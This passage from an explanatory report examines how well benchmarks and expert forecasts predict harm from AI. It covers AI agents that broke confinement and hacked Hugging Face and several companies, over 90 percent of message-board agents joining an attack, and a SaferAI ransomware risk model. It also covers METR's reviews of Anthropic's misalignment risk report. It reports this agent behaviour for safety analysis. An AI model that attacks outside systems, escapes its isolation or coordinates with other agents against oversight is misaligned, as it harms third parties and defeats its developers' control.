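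The same model can also behave very differently under different instructions. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, a model's tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym could fall by more than 99% when it ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. Testers remove much of that setup to measure a model's maximum ability, so the best conditions for measuring capability can be misleading about how the model tends to behave.

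Developers already run separate tests of models' propensity to misbehave, but Anthropic's had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It has since added one, and expects that other gaps in its tests remain.

### Whether high scores gave a warning

The day after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the models' ability to carry it out shouldn't have surprised anyone. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could reliably take over AISI's earlier simulated company networks, and Sol had discovered new flaws in widely used software in Irregular's tests. The agents needed the same skills to break into Hugging Face.

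Epoch AI is right about this, and it counts as a success for capability tests. A developer that knows its model can break into real software should assume the model can also break into the software that confines it, even if the developer doesn't know how likely the model is to try. OpenAI had accepted part of this conclusion, since it isolated its agents, but it overestimated how well the isolation would work.

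The warning was less clear before the event than it looks in hindsight. On ExploitGym itself, Claude Mythos Preview had solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 had solved 120, according to Forkast. Those scores, 17 and 13 percent of the benchmark, could easily have seemed weak. If only 60 to 70 percent of the tasks are possible, Mythos Preview had solved 25 to 29 percent of the possible ones.

Benchmarks also normally test agents working separately. METR thinks the agents on the message board reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Scores for isolated agents would therefore have understated what hundreds of them could do together.

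### How common such incidents are

These cases don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because companies looked for serious incidents and published what they found. Anthropic warned in July that its first three cases "were not part of a controlled, experimental comparison", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe as the four. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate, because in many of those runs the model had no internet access or no reason to attack anything.

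In the Hugging Face figures, the share of agents that attacked depends heavily on which agents are counted. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5 percent of them. But of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. The first figure is low mostly because few agents found the message board, not because those that found it rarely joined the attack.

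The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to record them systematically. To calculate an incident rate from such records, the companies would also have to count the runs in which an agent could have done harm but didn't.

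## Forecasts and models that turn scores into estimates of harm

Nobody has the counts needed to calculate how often AI agents or AI-assisted criminals cause harm, let alone how that rate changes with a benchmark score. Researchers who want a figure have had to ask people to estimate it, or build it up from many smaller estimates.

### Seventy-seven forecasts of one trial

Before the results of Active Site's laboratory trial were reported, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The forecasters were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the forecasts with the share of novices who completed all three core tasks.

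| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists, median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the estimate of 27 percent had been right, about 21 of the 77 people in the AI group would have finished. Only four did, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance.

The virologists were furthest off, mainly because they overestimated how many novices would succeed without AI. They expected 30 percent to succeed, more than four times the actual share. They expected AI to raise that share by only a third, whereas the superforecasters expected it to double. The virologists seem to have underestimated how hard their own work is for a beginner. Someone who thinks laboratory work is easy once you know what to do will also tend to read too much into a high score on a knowledge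 test. With only 17 virologists, though, none of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant.

The survey is only indirect evidence of how experts interpret benchmarks, because nobody asked the forecasters to convert a VCT score into a success rate. But o3 had outscored virologists on VCT months earlier, and METR concluded in its article on the trial that the risk was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmark results alone.

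The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3 percent. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results, and the median fell to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

Such a small change may be reasonable. The definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices using chatbots. The trial also tested models from 2025, while the question was about 2028. The forecasters' disagreement is more worrying. The middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, so a government could have got an answer 200 times higher by asking a different person. The range was much narrower in the second survey, but the forecasters had seen one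 another's answers by then, and closer agreement doesn't necessarily make their estimates more accurate.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what results from a future trial would change their minds. If 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7 percent, so the forecasters thought a fivefold gain in the laboratory would roughly double the risk. They expected a much smaller gain, with 7 percent of the AI group succeeding in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030. They may have overcorrected, since they had just learned that their first forecasts were far too high. By contrast, benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

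### A risk model for ransomware

An outbreak forecast is a single number, so it is hard to see why two people disagree. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) split the judgement about cyber risk into smaller ones. Their team, led by SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a major state. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

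The example they describe most fully is ransomware against a company with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers get in through a flaw in a public web application, copy the company's files, encrypt the originals and demand money. Without AI, the estimate is:

**10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year**

The 6.4 percent comes from multiplying the chances of success at each step, such as 65 percent for spreading to other machines and 80 percent for encrypting the data. The $0.8 million combines a victim's recovery costs of $650,000 with an average ransom of $165,000, calculated by assuming that 30 percent of victims pay $550,000 each.

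Even this baseline depends heavily on judgement, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. About 30 percent of victims pay, according to two sources. A survey by the security company Sophos gave at least 56 percent, possibly because Sophos asked about each company's worst attack. Using 56 percent would raise the estimated total by about 18 percent. Doubling the number of criminal groups would double the total, and that number is harder to check than the share of victims who pay.

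Murray and colleagues tested whether the result was plausible. Their result implies that each gang member brings in about $210,000 a year in ransoms, before costs. If every ransomware attacker earned about the same, victims worldwide would pay around $600 million a year, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. The ransom part of the baseline is probably not wildly wrong, though this check relies on a rough guess at the number of attackers.

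### How a score becomes a chance of success

The risk model represents AI capability using two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, the latter a set of 40 real security flaws from programmes that reward outsiders for reporting them. Murray and colleagues ranked the tasks by difficulty and converted an AI model's score into the hardest task it could be expected to solve. They then asked experts, for example, how likely attackers would be to get into the network if they had an AI that could solve a given task and every easier one.

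Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, answered these questions for the ransomware model. Each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of difficulty, giving a best guess and a plausible range for each of the 50 combinations. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them. The model's connection between score and harm therefore comes entirely from their judgment, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no verifiable data link a benchmark score to any of these factors.

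The benchmark is at least relevant to some steps. BountyBench includes flaws in public web applications, which these attackers exploit to get in. For ransom negotiations, however, the team used Cybench, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles give some idea of how well an attacker could encrypt the files, though they concede that neither benchmark suits this step. Across the nine scenarios, AI from late 2025 increased the estimated harm most for phishing, because it can research victims and write personal emails. Neither benchmark tests these skills, so that estimate must have come from what the estimators already believed about AI.

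Experts at the workshop also disagreed about questions that no hacking test could settle. Some expected AI to bring new gangs into the business by making the technical work easier. Others replied that the technical work isn't what keeps people out. The LockBit gang, for example, asked would-be partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and a gang without a known name may struggle to make a credible threat. The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for the chances of success at each step.

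Human experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, which involved ransomware. For the others, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, which had both human and simulated estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total harm than the model did, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. In two other scenarios, the simulated experts' estimates implied that AI from 2025 would reduce harm, partly because they expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the baseline did, which lowered the average.

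### How the uncertainty spreads

To combine the estimates, a computer picks a value for each factor from one expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The table shows the simulated experts' results for the ransomware scenario. Five percent of the results fall below the low figure and five percent fall above the high one.

| | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
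| Groups | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attempts per group per year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.3 million | $0.7 million | $1.8 million |
| Total harm per year, AI of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Total harm per year, AI that solves the hardest tasks used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

With late-2025 AI, the high estimate of total harm is about 200 times the low one. The range would be far wider still if all the factors were at their lowest or highest together, but that rarely happens. (The most likely total looks almost the same as the baseline of $102 million, but the two aren't comparable. The baseline multiplies best guesses, whereas $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution.)

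Replacing the AI of late 2025 with one that solves the hardest tasks raises the most likely harm by a factor of 1.9, which is small compared with the 200-fold uncertainty about the harm either AI would do. Better benchmark measurements would therefore hardly narrow the estimate. All four factors contribute similar amounts of uncertainty, so the team would also need much better information about criminals and their victims.

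The Cybench half of the model can no longer reflect much further progress in AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best AI model when the team ran its simulations in October 2025, had solved 55 percent of the Cybench tasks it attempted. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of them, so GPT-6 Astra would get almost the same result as Opus 4.6 on every factor tied to Cybench.

Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and they leave out new defences. An earlier expert study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), separated an attacker's chance of gaining access to an AI's abilities from their chance of success once they have it. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a similar factor as safeguards improve.

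They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and the wide ranges support that advice. The model is more useful for finding out why people disagree. If two experts' estimates for AI and ransomware differ tenfold, they can trace the difference to a particular input, such as the number of gangs, and then look for evidence about it.

### Proposals for calibrating tests

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose replacing some of this guesswork with measurements. Researchers can't have volunteers carry out a dangerous task, so they use a safe stand-in, such as writing a protocol for making a harmless protein. Vaccaro and colleagues would describe each task with 18 numbers, covering things like the expertise, tools and coordination it requires, and calculate how similar two tasks are. They would then measure AI uplift on many pairs of tasks, to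 learn how similar a stand-in must be before it predicts uplift on the other task. Their worked example uses this formula:

**Chance that a stand-in is valid = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.75 + 1.59 × similarity))**

A similarity of 0.78 gives an 88 percent chance that the stand-in is valid. The 0.75 and 1.59 are invented for illustration and give a 68 percent chance even at zero similarity, so the example is no evidence that any real stand-in works. The standard for "valid" is also low, since a correlation of 0.25 would be enough, and that explains only about 6 percent of the variation in uplift on the real task. Nobody can measure that uplift for the most dangerous tasks, so researchers would have to work out the relationship from pairs of harmless tasks and hope that it still held.

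Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would fit a regression to past trials, use it to estimate the uplift from each new model, and run human trials only as spot checks or when a prediction is alarming. The regression would estimate the link between score and outcome that SaferAI's experts had to guess. There isn't much data for it yet. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine sets of published results on harmful tasks, but only five include an uplift ratio, and the tasks differ. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, which makes it hard to tell which benchmarks matter.

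They recommend deciding in advance how much uplift would be worrying, such as fivefold, and then testing whether the data exclude it. By that standard, the Active Site result is more reassuring than it first appears. The trial was too small to detect a doubling, but the upper limit of its confidence interval was 2.62, well below the fivefold gain that forecasters thought would double the risk of an outbreak. This applies only to novices using that summer's models, and the organisers hadn't chosen fivefold as their threshold beforehand.

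Ability profiles are another way to predict performance on tasks that nobody has tested. Prunty and colleagues used their method of rating test questions to profile six AI systems on 18 abilities, such as working memory, and asked 410 employees how important each ability was to their work. They didn't ask how much of each ability the work required. The resulting scores can therefore help an employer choose which tasks to try with AI, but they can't show whether a system is good enough to succeed, which a danger test has to show.

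Prunty and colleagues argue that experts are better at describing their own work than at predicting what AI can do. This seems generally right, but the virologists' forecasts suggest that experts can also misjudge how hard their work is for other people.

METR's article has a simpler plan, to check benchmarks against a large trial every six months. At the Active Site trial's price, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million, somewhat more than VCT and LAB-Bench together cost to make. Developers can reuse the two benchmarks on every new model, but according to the article, a benchmark loses much of its value once models beat the experts, which now often takes only months. VCT is an extreme case, because o3 already beat the experts in the study that introduced the benchmark. A trial may therefore cost about as much as a benchmark per month of useful life.

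Two trials a year would produce calibration data slowly. Active Site let everyone in the AI group choose among several models, so its result can't be matched to any one model's scores. To fix this, organisers would need a separate group for each model, and therefore more participants. The plan also depends on being able to respond to a bad result. A company can strengthen the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

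### The case for benchmarks

Human trials are too slow to cover every new model, whereas a developer can run the same benchmark on each one before release. Murray and colleagues add that a trial can measure only AI that already exists. With a benchmark, experts can at least consider what a more capable AI would mean.

Benchmarks also rank models, and there is a little evidence that the ranking matters outside the benchmark. Vaccaro and colleagues' list includes two tasks on which Anthropic compared several of its models with people working without AI.

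| Model | Uplift in planning to acquire a biological weapon | Uplift in a virus reconstruction task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 1.97 |

On both tasks, people gained more from the newer or larger models. This is weak evidence that benchmark scores are relevant to misuse, because participants were scored on their work rather than on any real result, the list gives no sample sizes, and only Opus 4's gain on the planning task was statistically significant. It does fit AISI's finding that scores on single hacking tasks separated the models that could complete a whole network attack from those that couldn't.

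According to METR's article, developers could reasonably use biology benchmarks to help rule out danger while models scored below experts.

The best argument for benchmarks today is that they give early warning. According to METR's article, filters for requests about weapons probably took teams of engineers months to build, and a developer that waited for a trial to find serious uplift would need them immediately. Anthropic turned on stronger protections in May 2025, just before the start of the Active Site trial, which found little benefit for novices. The protections look early in hindsight, but they gave the company time to find weaknesses in its filters and reduce mistaken refusals before better models arrived. Acting early mostly just annoyed some biologists, which is a much smaller harm than the epidemic that could have resulted from acting too late.

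This argument justifies using a high score as a reason to prepare, but it doesn't help estimate how much harm to expect or when. It also becomes less persuasive as precautions get more burdensome. For example, delaying a useful medical model for two years because of a false alarm could also lead to deaths.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers still argue that catastrophe is unlikely because their models aren't capable enough, but they now base this argument on much more than benchmark scores. Anthropic claims in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It concludes partly from this that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend.

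In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low in July 2026. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They considered the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

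If a model's limited capabilities are the main protection against harm, that protection will weaken as models improve, and developers need to know when that happens. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this is becoming harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on having seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and on some further evidence from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had scores from 212 benchmarks, but it also relied on a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic staff.

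In November, METR reviewed another part of the August report, on the danger that AI could speed up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.
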